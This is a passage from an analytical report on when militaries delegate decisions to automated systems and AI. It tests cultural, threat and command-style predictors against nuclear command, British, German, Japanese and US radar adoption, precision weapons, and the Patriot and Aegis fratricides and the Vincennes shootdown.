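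Research on nuclear command helps explain the attraction. Peter Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992/93) describes an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never go off without an order, but steps toward one goal tend to undermine the other. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons centralized, which guards against unauthorized use but may prevent retaliation if an enemy destroys the capital. Under delegative control, lower commanders have the authority and ability to use the weapons, which makes retaliation more certain but a rogue launch easier. Automation seems to avoid this trade-off, because a machine could retaliate without leaving the choice to any officer.

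The Soviet Perimeter system was an attempt at something similar. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts that Horowitz reviews, the system contacted the General Staff when it detected a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, transferred launch authority to local commanders. This version is only partly an example of a regime replacing officers, because it gave them the authority to launch.

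Rulers also have reasons to distrust machines. Horowitz expects autocrats to look sceptical at first, because they want to centralize force, not hand it to software. He thinks distrust of their own people could eventually outweigh this reluctance, but that is a deduction, not an empirical finding. Autocrats who fear coups also often keep several rival forces so that none can seize power alone, and a single centralized robotic army would remove that protection. Horowitz adds that Leninist regimes such as China's tend not to set forces against each other, so they should be more willing to centralize. Whether China's leaders distrust their officers enough to replace their judgement with a machine's is a separate empirical question.

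To control the machines, a ruler must also control the people who write the software, label the data and install the updates. A ruler who replaces 500 officers with a system that 20 engineers understand has fewer people to watch, but any one of the engineers may be able to do more damage than an officer could.

Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, improves on Feaver's scheme by asking when leaders delegate instead of whether they do. No country can fire a nuclear weapon without eventually giving somebody in the field the means to do so. Arceneaux therefore separates states that hand over this ability in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in a crisis. Timing matters for AI too. The sample question about Country X's navy covers only peacetime, so it would resolve as no even if the navy planned to switch to automatic fire in the first hour of a war.

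Arceneaux uses three predictors to explain these choices in India, Pakistan and apartheid-era South Africa: whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how independent the military is. He also repeats the nuclear scholar Vipin Narang's complaint that earlier theories didn't specify which factor matters more when a state's enemies push it one way and its civil-military relations push it the other. The same complaint applies to AI. If a ruler fears both a foreign missile strike and a coup, the first fear is a reason to let batteries fire automatically and the second is a reason to keep personal control over when they fire.

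The command-style and substitution arguments can both be right, because mission command describes how officers treat their subordinates, whereas substitution concerns how a ruler treats the officers. If the command-style argument holds, junior officers should control the system's settings and use it to act faster on their own. If substitution holds, leaders in the capital should control the settings, and officers on the spot should be unable to override them. Knowing who can change the settings is therefore better evidence than knowing how automated the system is.

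### Institutions and routine

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, focuses on the task rather than on trust. An AI system needs good data and prior agreement about what people want from its predictions. Companies can often provide both because laws, standards and contracts make their environment fairly regular, but war usually destroys that regularity. Lindsay concludes that militaries can automate a task successfully to the extent that they have institutionalized it, meaning that rules, procedures and shared expectations already govern how people do it.

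Lindsay tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified in 2017 as favourable to machine learning. They include plenty of data, clear feedback, a problem that changes slowly, no need to explain each decision and some tolerance for error. Lindsay finds that combat meets few of them. Tolerance for error is the easiest to meet, since commanders expect some bombs to miss, but there is none in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Logistics, personnel work and intelligence analysis meet the conditions better than combat does.

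Part of this list is dated because it excluded tasks that require long chains of reasoning or broad background knowledge, which AI models now handle far better than in 2017. The conditions about explanation and error are less dated, because they depend on what courts and commanders demand rather than on what the software can do.

Lindsay's argument complicates the one about command style. An army that scripts its operations has already done much of the work of automating them. The French army of the 1930s practised what it called the methodical battle, in which every unit followed a strict timetable and headquarters tried to leave nothing to improvisation. Such an army would have produced uniform records and clear rules, both useful for training and directing an AI system. On this reasoning, detailed command favours delegation, at least until an enemy does something the script doesn't cover.

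Lindsay expects AI to make strong institutions stronger, even authoritarian ones, and sees surveillance and censorship as especially suitable uses. But he expects militaries that use AI to depend more on people, who must repair the systems and decide what the systems should predict. If so, a ruler who buys AI to depend less on officers may not succeed.

### Seven features to look for

The theories suggest seven features that a forecaster could check. One, service identity, is the part of a service's culture that marks some work, such as flying fighters, as the real job. Another, treatment of error, means which mistakes end careers. In the table, "more" and "less" mean more or less delegation than in a similar military that lacks the feature.

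| Feature | Predicted direction | Mechanism | Observable sign | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command style | Disputed: mission command means more if trust extends to machines, less if officers prize human initiative | Officers are used to unsupervised action, or see machines as competitors | Who may change a system's mode in exercises; how much units differ | Bad communications force units to act alone |
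| Political control of officers | More where rulers distrust officers, mainly in systems run from the capital; less if they also distrust the machine | Software replaces people who might disobey | Promotion for loyalty; rival armed forces; who holds the override | Fear of a foreign first strike; too few skilled officers |
| Reliance on procedure | More, especially in logistics and identifying objects | Routines supply data and settled rules | Written checklists and recorded results that predate the AI system | The task is simply more regular |
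| Treatment of error | Less where superiors punish wrongful attacks; more where they punish missed ones | Staff avoid the mistake that would cost them most | Inquiries, trials and promotions after past accidents | One mistake really is costlier, as near a busy airport |
| Service identity | Less in the work that defines the service; more elsewhere | Officers protect the jobs that bring status | Career backgrounds of senior officers; past disputes over drones | The prized work is harder to automate |
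| Legal oversight | Less formal authority for AI; reliance may not change | Lawyers require approval and records | Weapons reviews; lawyers in operations rooms; published investigations | Government policy or allies' demands |
| Tolerance of casualties | More where tolerance is low | Machines replace people in danger | Past withdrawals after losses; spending on protecting crews | A shortage of recruits; money to buy machines |

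Fear of casualties predicts whether a military will buy uncrewed weapons more reliably than whether it will let them choose targets, because a remotely piloted drone protects personnel just as well as an autonomous one does. This fear leads to delegation mainly when an enemy jams the radio link or when the military has more drones than operators.

### Avoiding circular explanations

A cultural explanation can easily assume what it is supposed to prove. Suppose an analyst says that a navy lets its guns fire automatically because it has a culture of trusting technology, but the only evidence for that culture is the automatic guns. The explanation could never be wrong, because if the navy had kept its guns on manual, the analyst would have said it had a cautious culture. Katzenstein (1996) raises this criticism in *Alternative Perspectives on National Security*, which opens the volume that contains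 Kier's chapter, and quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who accused sociological explanations of politics of "circularity and vacuousness".

The two arguments about trust make the danger worse because an analyst can explain any outcome after the fact. If a trusting military delegates, the analyst can cite the command-style argument, and if it refuses, the analyst can say that it values human initiative. If a distrustful regime delegates, the analyst can cite substitution, and if it refuses, the analyst can say that the ruler fears the machine. A forecaster therefore has to choose between these explanations before seeing the result.

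Evidence about culture should also come from behaviour other than the AI decision being forecast. To code how a navy treats error, a forecaster could read its inquiries into collisions and friendly fire from before it owned an automated gun. The date matters because adopting AI can also change a military's culture. Lindsay expects militaries that adopt AI to introduce more formal procedures so that the systems will work, so an army's checklists in 2026 may be a result of software it bought in 2022. Ideally, one person would code the culture from the old records and another would code the delegation, without either seeing the other's answers.

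Kier's study of France offers two further checks. The first is whether the culture predates the decision it is supposed to explain. The second is whether the mechanism appears in what officers wrote and said when they made the decision. If culture led a navy to keep its guns under manual control, its staff papers should mention the habits or beliefs in the theory. Papers that mention only a faulty sensor would be evidence against the cultural explanation, although officers don't always record their real reasons.

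Even culture coded with care may only be standing in for something else. Imagine 24 militaries, half of which practise mission command. Seven of those 12 delegate a certain decision, compared with five of the 12 that practise detailed command. Mission command seems to help. But now separate them by threat:

| | Mission command | Detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| High threat | 6 of 8 delegate | 3 of 4 delegate |
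| Low threat | 1 of 4 delegates | 2 of 8 delegate |

Militaries facing the same level of threat delegate at the same rate under either command style (three-quarters under high threat and one-quarter under low). Mission command looked important only because more of the militaries that practise it faced dangerous enemies. Comparing services within one country avoids some of this problem because the services share a government and much of the same threat, though they still do different jobs.

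A forecaster can't separate all seven features in this way. Even if each had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and far fewer militaries than that reveal much about how they use AI. A safer approach is to pick two or three features in advance, write down whether each should raise or lower the forecast, and accept the result if they don't improve it.

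## Testing the predictors on radar and precision weapons

Militaries made similar choices about two older technologies. Radar finds distant objects by the radio waves they reflect, and officers had to decide how far to act on radar readings they could not confirm by sight. They also had to decide whether to reorganize their forces around the accurate long-range fire of precision-guided weapons, which steer toward a target after launch. Both histories are long enough for a forecaster to check the predictors against them.

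We have to state the predictions before comparing them with what happened, although we already know who won the Battle of Britain. To limit the effect of hindsight, the table below takes the predictions from the theories as their advocates stated them.

| Predictor | Radar: who should reorganize around it first? | Precision weapons: who should change, and how? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and civilian pressure | Britain, within reach of German bombers; the United States last | The Soviet Union, which faced NATO's weapons, and Israel, which had hostile neighbours |
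| Adoption capacity | The United States for its money, or Germany for its engineers | The United States, which had the money and the electronics |
| Command-style argument | Germany, where officers were used to trusting subordinates | No prediction, since a person still chooses the target |
| Service identity | Services devoted to attack should be slow: Germany's, Japan's and also the Royal Air Force (RAF), which prized bombing | Services should buy weapons that improve their favourite work and resist ideas that would replace it |

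A military reorganizes around radar when it directs its fighters, guns or ships using a shared picture made from radar reports, instead of relying on what each pilot or captain can see. Radar is a weaker test of the threat prediction than of the others, because Posen developed his theory partly from interwar Britain and Germany.

### Britain's air defence in 1940

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer showed shipowners a device that could detect objects about five kilometres away by their radio reflections. They were impressed, but nobody bought one. *From Radio to Radar* (Beyerchen, 1996) concludes that an invention becomes a successful innovation when laymen can imagine what it makes possible.

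By the mid-1930s British officers could easily imagine it. In the RAF's 1934 air-defence exercise, fighters intercepted only two in five attacking aircraft, according to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026). A government committee estimated that fighters needed 16 minutes' warning of bombers flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting them about 70 miles out.

Hugh Dowding led Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, and described its system in an official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946). A daylight raid passed through the system in four steps:

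1. Radar stations on the coast detected the raid. The main stations, called Chain Home, stood about 30 miles apart and could detect aircraft about 80 miles away on average, but they missed anything flying below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations covered the low approaches out to about 30 miles. Inland, the Observer Corps followed raids by eye and ear.
2. The stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Two stations often placed the same aircraft in different spots, so the staff compared readings, discarded the surplus and settled on one track. They also judged whether the aircraft were hostile, which Dowding called their most difficult and most important task.
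3. The staff passed the track to operations rooms at headquarters, in the regional groups and in the smaller sectors within each group. The group commander chose which sector would meet the raid and how many fighters to send. The sector commander chose the units.
4. The sector's controllers directed the pilots by radio. Some fighters transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute so that ground stations could locate them. With both sides plotted on one table, a controller could give the pilots a height and a course until they saw the enemy.

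A radar report could reach the sectors in as little as four minutes, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a Pentagon Office of Net Assessment study that draws heavily on Beyerchen. In that time a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour would cover nearly 17 miles.

The system changed who made several decisions:

| Decision | Fighters on patrol without radar | Fighter Command in 1940 |
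|---|---|---|
| Is something there, and is it hostile? | Observers and pilots, from what they saw or heard | Filter room staff |
| Which part of the force should meet it? | Whoever had planned the patrols | Group commander |
| Where should the fighters fly? | The patrol plan, then the pilots as they searched | Sector commander and controllers |
| How should they attack? | Pilots | Pilots |

Pilots lost the freedom to hunt for the enemy themselves. They tended to ignore orders from men at desks, so the RAF usually put former pilots in charge of the sectors. Dowding thought it "quite impossible" to centralize tactical control at headquarters, so he did not direct the fighting from there. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* calls the arrangement "centralised command and de-centralised control". Headquarters kept the right to set tactical methods,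 according to the part of Dowding's despatch on the autumn fighting, published in The London Gazette.

The filter room had no authority over fighters, but group and sector commanders mostly responded to the tracks its staff created. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers adds that observers inland could not start a new track unless the filter room had already built one. An observer who saw bombers that radar had missed therefore couldn't simply add them to the map. In January 1940 operational researchers complained that the filter room's staff had taken on too much control and were doing the work badly. On the delegation grid, the staff only informed, but reliance on them was very high.

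Commanders still used the same picture in different ways. Keith Park, whose group defended the southeast, usually sent squadrons up quickly and in small numbers. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who led the neighbouring group, preferred to assemble several squadrons into a large formation before attacking. Dowding did not settle their disagreement, so command style varied even within Fighter Command.

### Why the RAF reorganized

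Threat explains why Britain wanted this system but not why it took so long. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* notes that the RAF took nearly two decades to create a dedicated organization, despite growing threats from France and Germany.

Much of the pressure to develop radar came from civilians. In 1934 the government favoured the RAF in a £50 million rearmament bill, and in 1935 the Air Ministry formed a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. Cortes argues that the scientists' involvement in strategy, operations and tactics, where the RAF had previously not wanted civilian experts, was central to its success. The RAF could still reject their advice. Dowding supported radar from inside the service, where he had to compete for money with advocates of strategic bombing. This fits Posen's account of civilians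 working with unconventional officers. It also suggests that the service-identity prediction failed for the RAF because a service's dominant group doesn't always get its way.

Habit also helped, because the RAF had some practice at acting on plotted sightings before radar existed. During the First World War, observers around London had telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff moved markers across a large map. In 1936 the RAF began trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, on how to turn radar reports into interceptions. Planners expected the trials to take a few months, but they lasted two years. By the end of 1936 the RAF was confident of intercepting 90 percent of daylight raids that kept a constant altitude. In the 1939 exercises, scientists noticed that staff often lost a raid's track as it passed from one section to the next, and recommended that one officer work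 solely on keeping tracks continuous.

All this supports Lindsay's argument that militaries can automate tasks they have already institutionalized. By 1940 Fighter Command had a standard way to report a raid, number it, hand it over and correct mistakes, so its officers could rely on a track without knowing who had produced it.

The best evidence that organizational culture matters comes from comparing two British services that had the same government, the same enemy and access to much of the same science. The British Army wanted radar to aim its anti-aircraft guns. But the War Office, which ran the army, did not want scientists to propose projects or work closely with serving officers, according to the historian Louis Brown, whose account the Office of Net Assessment uses. Nobody worked out how to link the radars to the guns, and crews had to improvise connections during the first month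 of the Battle of Britain. Anti-aircraft artillery also had low prestige, and its early radar sets were crude, so culture was not the only difference. Even so, neither a national threat nor a national character can easily explain why the two services treated the same scientists so differently.

Historians disagree about how much radar contributed to the victory. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* treats the idea that radar was pivotal as a myth. The test doesn't depend on the answer, because the predictors concern who reorganized around radar.

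### Germany

Before the war Germany had a broader range of radar sets than anyone else, and its sets were generally more precise and rugged. On the second day of the war German radar detected British bombers approaching Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers headed home. When the bombers returned in December, the defenders reacted in time, and only 10 of the 24 aircraft got back to Britain.

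The German air force, the Luftwaffe, treated early radar mainly as a way to need fewer ground observers. It connected the radar sets to the observers' existing communications network, which was too slow and had too little capacity for the new information. The RAF had benefited from an old routine, but the Luftwaffe's old routine held it back because nobody redesigned it. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a military has procedures and whether it is changing them to suit a new system.

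Each German air district defended its own targets, and no central room combined the reports. At night this could lead to a cycle in which a controller sent fighters to where he expected the bombers to be, observers below reported the sound of aircraft, and the controller sent more fighters. German pilots and gunners could end up firing on their own side. Germany did not put its air-defence forces under one headquarters until February 1944.

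These facts count against the simple argument that trust in subordinates carries over to new technology. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* traces the Luftwaffe's priorities to the German army's tradition of mission command, manoeuvre and quick, decisive land battles. If the argument were right, Germany should have reorganized first. Local independence may have made it harder to build a common picture, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of Germany's strategy. German leaders planned to attack, so they had less reason than Britain's to prepare for bombers over their own cities.

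The two air forces also had different tasks. Lindsay's chapter on the battle, *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, describes British air defence as a well-managed solution to a well-constrained problem. Germany was trying to coerce Britain from the air, which is inherently harder. A Luftwaffe with British habits might still have struggled to use radar for that purpose.

Threat did eventually have an effect. After Britain's strategic bombing campaign began in earnest in March 1942, the Luftwaffe centralized responsibility for radar development within about two months, but a central air-defence network took nearly two years. Rivalry between the services had already slowed Germany down. The navy hid its excellent air-warning radar from the Luftwaffe until 1938, and when Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, complained, the navy replied that his service could invent its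 own.

Service identity predicts how each service used radar better than it predicts whether the service bought any. The German navy put radar on surface raiders to hunt merchant ships, but never installed its air-warning radar on warships. This fits a navy that thought mostly about attack, but also one that had sensibly concentrated on raiders and submarines because it was too weak to fight the British fleet.

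### Japan

The Japanese engineer Yagi Hidetsugu invented a directional antenna in 1926 that Britain and the United States later used in their radars. Japan's armed forces did not realize how useful it was for radar until they captured British equipment in Singapore in 1942. Japan's navy had no shipborne surface-search or fire-control radar when its aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

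The Office of Net Assessment partly blames a strategic culture focused on the offensive, which made Japanese leaders less interested in radar because they considered it defensive. This is the service-identity prediction applied to a whole country's forces. But the Office acknowledges that David Evans and Mark Peattie, two historians of the Japanese navy, think the claim is possible but can't be proven.

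Factors other than culture could also explain Japan's delay in adopting radar. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States needed for a full radar program. Its electronics industry was small, and its army and navy ran separate projects with incompatible equipment. The navy also had excellent optics and well-trained lookouts, who sometimes spotted American ships before American radar detected the Japanese. A navy in that position could reasonably put off radar without any cultural resistance to it. The study reports an American post-war judgement that the high command's failure to see radar's value mattered most, but elsewhere it calls rivalry between the services the most significant obstacle.

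The Japanese navy quickly changed its mind about radar after seeing it used in attack. In March 1941 British ships surprised an Italian squadron at night near Cape Matapan in Greece and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers within five minutes. Japanese officers credited the victory entirely to radar, because they didn't know that British codebreakers had revealed the Italian fleet's movements. That August the navy ordered a crash radar program. Militaries still learn from other countries' wars, so a forecaster should ask what officers believe happened, even if those beliefs are wrong.

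In July 1943 a Japanese destroyer force used its flagship's radar to detect a stronger American force first, and then sank an American destroyer. Any cultural resistance to radar had not lasted long. Air defence was harder because it required one place to coordinate fighters and enough radio channels to reach them. The Japanese fleet had neither, so radar alone might not have helped much when American dive-bombers arrived almost unseen at Midway in 1942.

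### The United States

The United States entered the war with good equipment that it wasn't ready to use. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, an army radar detected the incoming aircraft near its maximum range of 150 miles, and the operators tracked them for almost 30 minutes. They reported the contact to an information centre with two people on duty. The senior officer had served only one previous watch, assumed the aircraft were American bombers, and did not telephone the fighter wing. Even if he had called, the army's alert level would have prevented a quick response.

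In this report's terms, the army had adopted radar, but its officers did not yet rely on it. Nobody had given the information centre the staff, procedures or friendly flight information that an inexperienced officer needed to act confidently on a strange report.

The U.S. Navy learned more gradually. It suffered significant losses in five major night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942, although it had more and better radar than the Japanese. The Navy concluded that each ship needed one place to combine radar information with that from every other source. It named this place the combat information centre in January 1943 and published doctrine for it six months later.

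Authority moved less than it had in the RAF. The centre's staff worked out where ships and aircraft were, and the commander still decided whether to fight but, as in Britain, depended on other people's interpretation of signals. At the Surigao Strait in October 1944, information from such centres helped American commanders defeat a Japanese force that had good lookouts and primitive radar but no comparable way to combine their reports.

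A navy that valued its captains' independence had therefore accepted a common picture within about a year of serious losses. It also had British help, including a standard vocabulary for directing fighters and a method for numbering raids. Combat experience and British procedures seem to have mattered more than any longstanding enthusiasm for instruments.

On the main prediction, ranking the countries by threat correctly puts Britain first but places the United States too low. Ranking them by money and engineering fails to put Britain first and gets the order of the others wrong, although the organizational side of adoption capacity fits well. The command-style argument wrongly puts Germany first. Service identity correctly predicted slow reorganization in Germany and Japan but was wrong about the RAF. Four countries in one war can't settle which theory is best, but they give a forecaster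 little reason to start with command style.

### Precision weapons and Adamsky's three countries

In the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, poorly trained Egyptian soldiers used guided weapons to destroy the equipment of much better trained Israelis from a distance. American and Soviet officers both studied the result, because losses at that rate would soon have exhausted their armies in Europe.

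*The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how differently the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to what Americans later called the revolution in military affairs, the idea that precision weapons, sensors and information technology had together changed the nature of war. Soviet theorists worked out the idea before their own forces had the equipment. The United States developed the weapons for about a decade without rethinking how wars worked. Israel was the first to use the whole combination of sensors, weapons and command in battle, although Egypt had already used guided weapons in 1973. Israel was also the last of the three to develop a theory of the technology.

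Adamsky explains the pattern through strategic culture, particularly habits of thought. Soviet officers learned to look for the whole system and to see military history as a series of revolutions. This let them imagine a future in which an army struck the enemy's headquarters, reserves and supplies without first breaking through the front. Americans thought more practically and valued guided weapons as a way to destroy more targets with the same forces. The Israelis also put practice before theory. Adamsky's evidence includes archival material from all three countries and interviews in Israel.

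The Soviet case passes one of the checks on cultural explanations, because the habit came before the outcome. Since the 1920s, Soviet officers had been developing theories of "deep battle", which meant attacking far behind the enemy's front. Some scholars find the argument convincing, including the strategist Eliot Cohen, who took from the book the lesson that "culture dominates technical choice".

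Farley, in *Sunday Book Review*, doubts that the framework could have predicted who would adopt these ideas, rather than explaining it afterwards. He also points out that the three countries are not independent cases, because they watched the same wars and responded to each other. Americans began to think seriously along Soviet lines only in the early 1990s, after translating Soviet military journals.

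Differences in resources, rather than national habits of thought, could explain much of this pattern. The United States was far ahead in the relevant electronics, so it could build and test weapons before agreeing on a theory. The Soviet Union lagged and could do little more than theorize. By the time Soviet officers largely agreed on the new doctrine, their country could not afford the equipment.

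Threat is another possible predictor. American long-range weapons and sensors endangered the second wave of Soviet forces, which planners expected to move up behind the front. Soviet officers therefore had reason to think about the whole system of sensors and weapons while the Americans were still improving the parts. Israel had recently suffered losses to guided weapons and expected to fight again soon, so it had reason to use whatever worked and leave the theory until later.

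A researcher could separate culture from these explanations by looking at fields in which the Soviet Union was technologically ahead. If theory still came first there, that would support the cultural explanation. Evidence that officers in other lagging militaries also theorized about weapons they couldn't build would instead support the resource explanation.

National culture is also a poor guide to how individuals think. A small group of Americans in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment reasoned much as the Soviet theorists did and gained real influence. It is also unclear how to classify Israel. Farley describes its officers as practical thinkers like the Americans, but Adamsky's categories can also group Israel with Russia as a society that looks at problems as wholes. If so, the Soviet Union and Israel shared a type of culture, yet the Soviet Union was the first to develop a theory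 and Israel was the last.

Israel performed poorly in its 2006 war with Hezbollah despite years of interest in the new ideas. Farley reports that Adamsky partly blames doctrine that was still incomplete and disputed within the Israeli military. On this account, a military can adopt the vocabulary of an innovation long before its officers agree on how to apply it. Farley suggests instead that the ideas suited an enemy with headquarters and supply networks to paralyse, and Hezbollah had few of these.

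Counts of weapons can also mislead. According to U.S. Air Force figures, guided weapons made up roughly 8 percent of the munitions that American-led air forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and about 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The share was about a third in the 1999 Kosovo war. But the new theory took hold in Washington soon after the 1991 war, so anyone using the share of guided weapons to measure how far American thinking had changed would have dated the change several years too late.

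### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020), by Strategic Command, the British military's joint command, argues that the principles behind Dowding's system still matter now that commanders receive far more information. The comparison works well for software that combines reports from many sensors, which was the filter room's job. Officers can rely on such software safely only after they have practised with it and learned where it fails.

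Radar did much less than an AI system can. It detected an echo, and people then decided whether the echo was hostile, which fighters to send and where to send them. A single AI system could take over the decisions in the first three rows of the earlier table and, if it controlled a weapon, those in the fourth row as well.

Radar's main limits were also fairly easy to learn. Dowding knew that his main stations missed aircraft below 1,000 feet, so the RAF built others to cover the gap. But an AI system may fail on a type of aircraft or a pattern of jamming that nobody thought to test, and an update can suddenly change which errors it makes.

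In daylight, pilots provided a final check because they had to see the enemy before firing, but darkness weakened that check. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. New ground radars then let controllers guide a single fighter close to a bomber, which the crew found with onboard radar, and the number of sorties per aircraft shot down fell to 47. Officers had a strong reason to accept closer direction, since pilots could find very little without it. But equipment alone was not enough here either. A Fighter Command despatch in The London Gazette records that the tactics for using these radars with night fighters "had yet to be" worked out when its author took command.

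Precision weapons are a weaker analogy for delegation because they carry out a human choice, only more accurately than an unguided bomb does. A laser-guided bomb steers toward a spot someone has marked, and a cruise missile can fly to coordinates a planner chose hours earlier. Authority shifts mainly between people, from the pilot who aims to the planner who supplies the coordinates. An officer who uses a guided bomb must trust its steering, but an officer who lets software choose the target must also trust the software to tell a military vehicle from a bus.

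A forecaster asking whether Country X's navy will let a system fire without approval can use these histories mostly for the steps before the shot, because Fighter Command's officers never had to decide whether the filter room should fire. If the navy's crews regularly exercise with a combined picture and have procedures for correcting it, the forecaster can expect them to rely on software that labels tracks. Their reliance makes automatic fire a little more likely, because a navy that doesn't trust the labels is unlikely to let a gun act on them.

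## Testing the predictors on automated air defence

By the 1980s two American services had systems that could fire weapons, which Fighter Command's filter room never did. The U.S. Army's Patriot is a land-based missile system, and Aegis is the combat system on some of the U.S. Navy's warships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them, and both have a mode in which the computer launches unless a person stops it. Both systems follow rules that people wrote in advance rather than patterns learned from data, but they are still the closest precedent for delegating lethal decisions to AI.

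The two services share a government and its laws, but the predictors give different forecasts of which should delegate more. Command style predicts more delegation in the Navy, because its officers already practise command by negation. Reliance on procedure predicts more in whichever service trains by fixed drills. Threat predicts more in the Army once its batteries had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave a crew almost no time to react.

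### Similar modes, different habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, matched the two systems' modes:

| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tracks, which the crew labels | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats, at which the crew may fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
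| Fires at whatever meets set criteria unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

(In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew enters into the computer, not a manual.)

The Army and Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several qualified officers and sailors shared the work of identifying a track and could do it by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured human decisions.

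Their evidence is better for the Army than for the Navy. They illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a 1991 training manual, which warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. The manual appeared three years after an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an airliner, so the accident may have caused the scepticism. The manual also told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct reply from it, so distrust of a machine can make a crew more likely to fire.

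Commanders' control over the settings also differed. An Aegis crew can switch on each rule separately and set its limits. On the day the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, one of its rules labelled an unknown aircraft an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A close-range gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The captain's standing orders let only him and his tactical action officer release weapons.

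Patriot's commanders had a cruder choice. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is crowded and much harder to interpret.

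When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. The war left the Army confident in the system, and it then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of this approach, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

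The Army went from forbidding automatic fire to preferring it in less than 20 years. A new kind of target and a wartime success explain that change better than any fixed Army attitude toward machines. Culture explains more about how the Army handled automatic fire, because its air-defence branch treated trust in the system as part of doing the job well.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the second one began to descend, its flight path matched the criteria a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's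 transponder should answer with a code, and got no reply. The battery's crew saw a missile on their screen coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

Several things had gone wrong before that minute. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of IFF codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

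Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the Patriot unit without hurting anyone.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave officers time to check the target again. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor, with no missile to find, hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

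Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, citing a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, gives a different account, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently checking the information. The difference affects how formal authority is coded, since Hawley describes a system that acts unless vetoed and Brookings describes one that only recommends. Actual reliance on the system was very high in both accounts.

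The Army had deployed its batteries expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, Patriot might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, according to Defense Science Board figures that Brookings reports. If Patriot had recognized all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Crews that had learned to trust the system in a war with many missiles and few aircraft would have needed to become much more sceptical, and nobody had trained them to do so.

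### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. After an Iraqi aircraft struck another American warship, the USS *Stark*, in 1987, the Navy's commanders had received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

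The ship's computers recorded its radar data and what its operators did at many of their consoles. The US Department of Defense investigation could therefore compare the recordings with the crew's reports and recollections (distances are in nautical miles):

| Time (GMT) | What the recordings show | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
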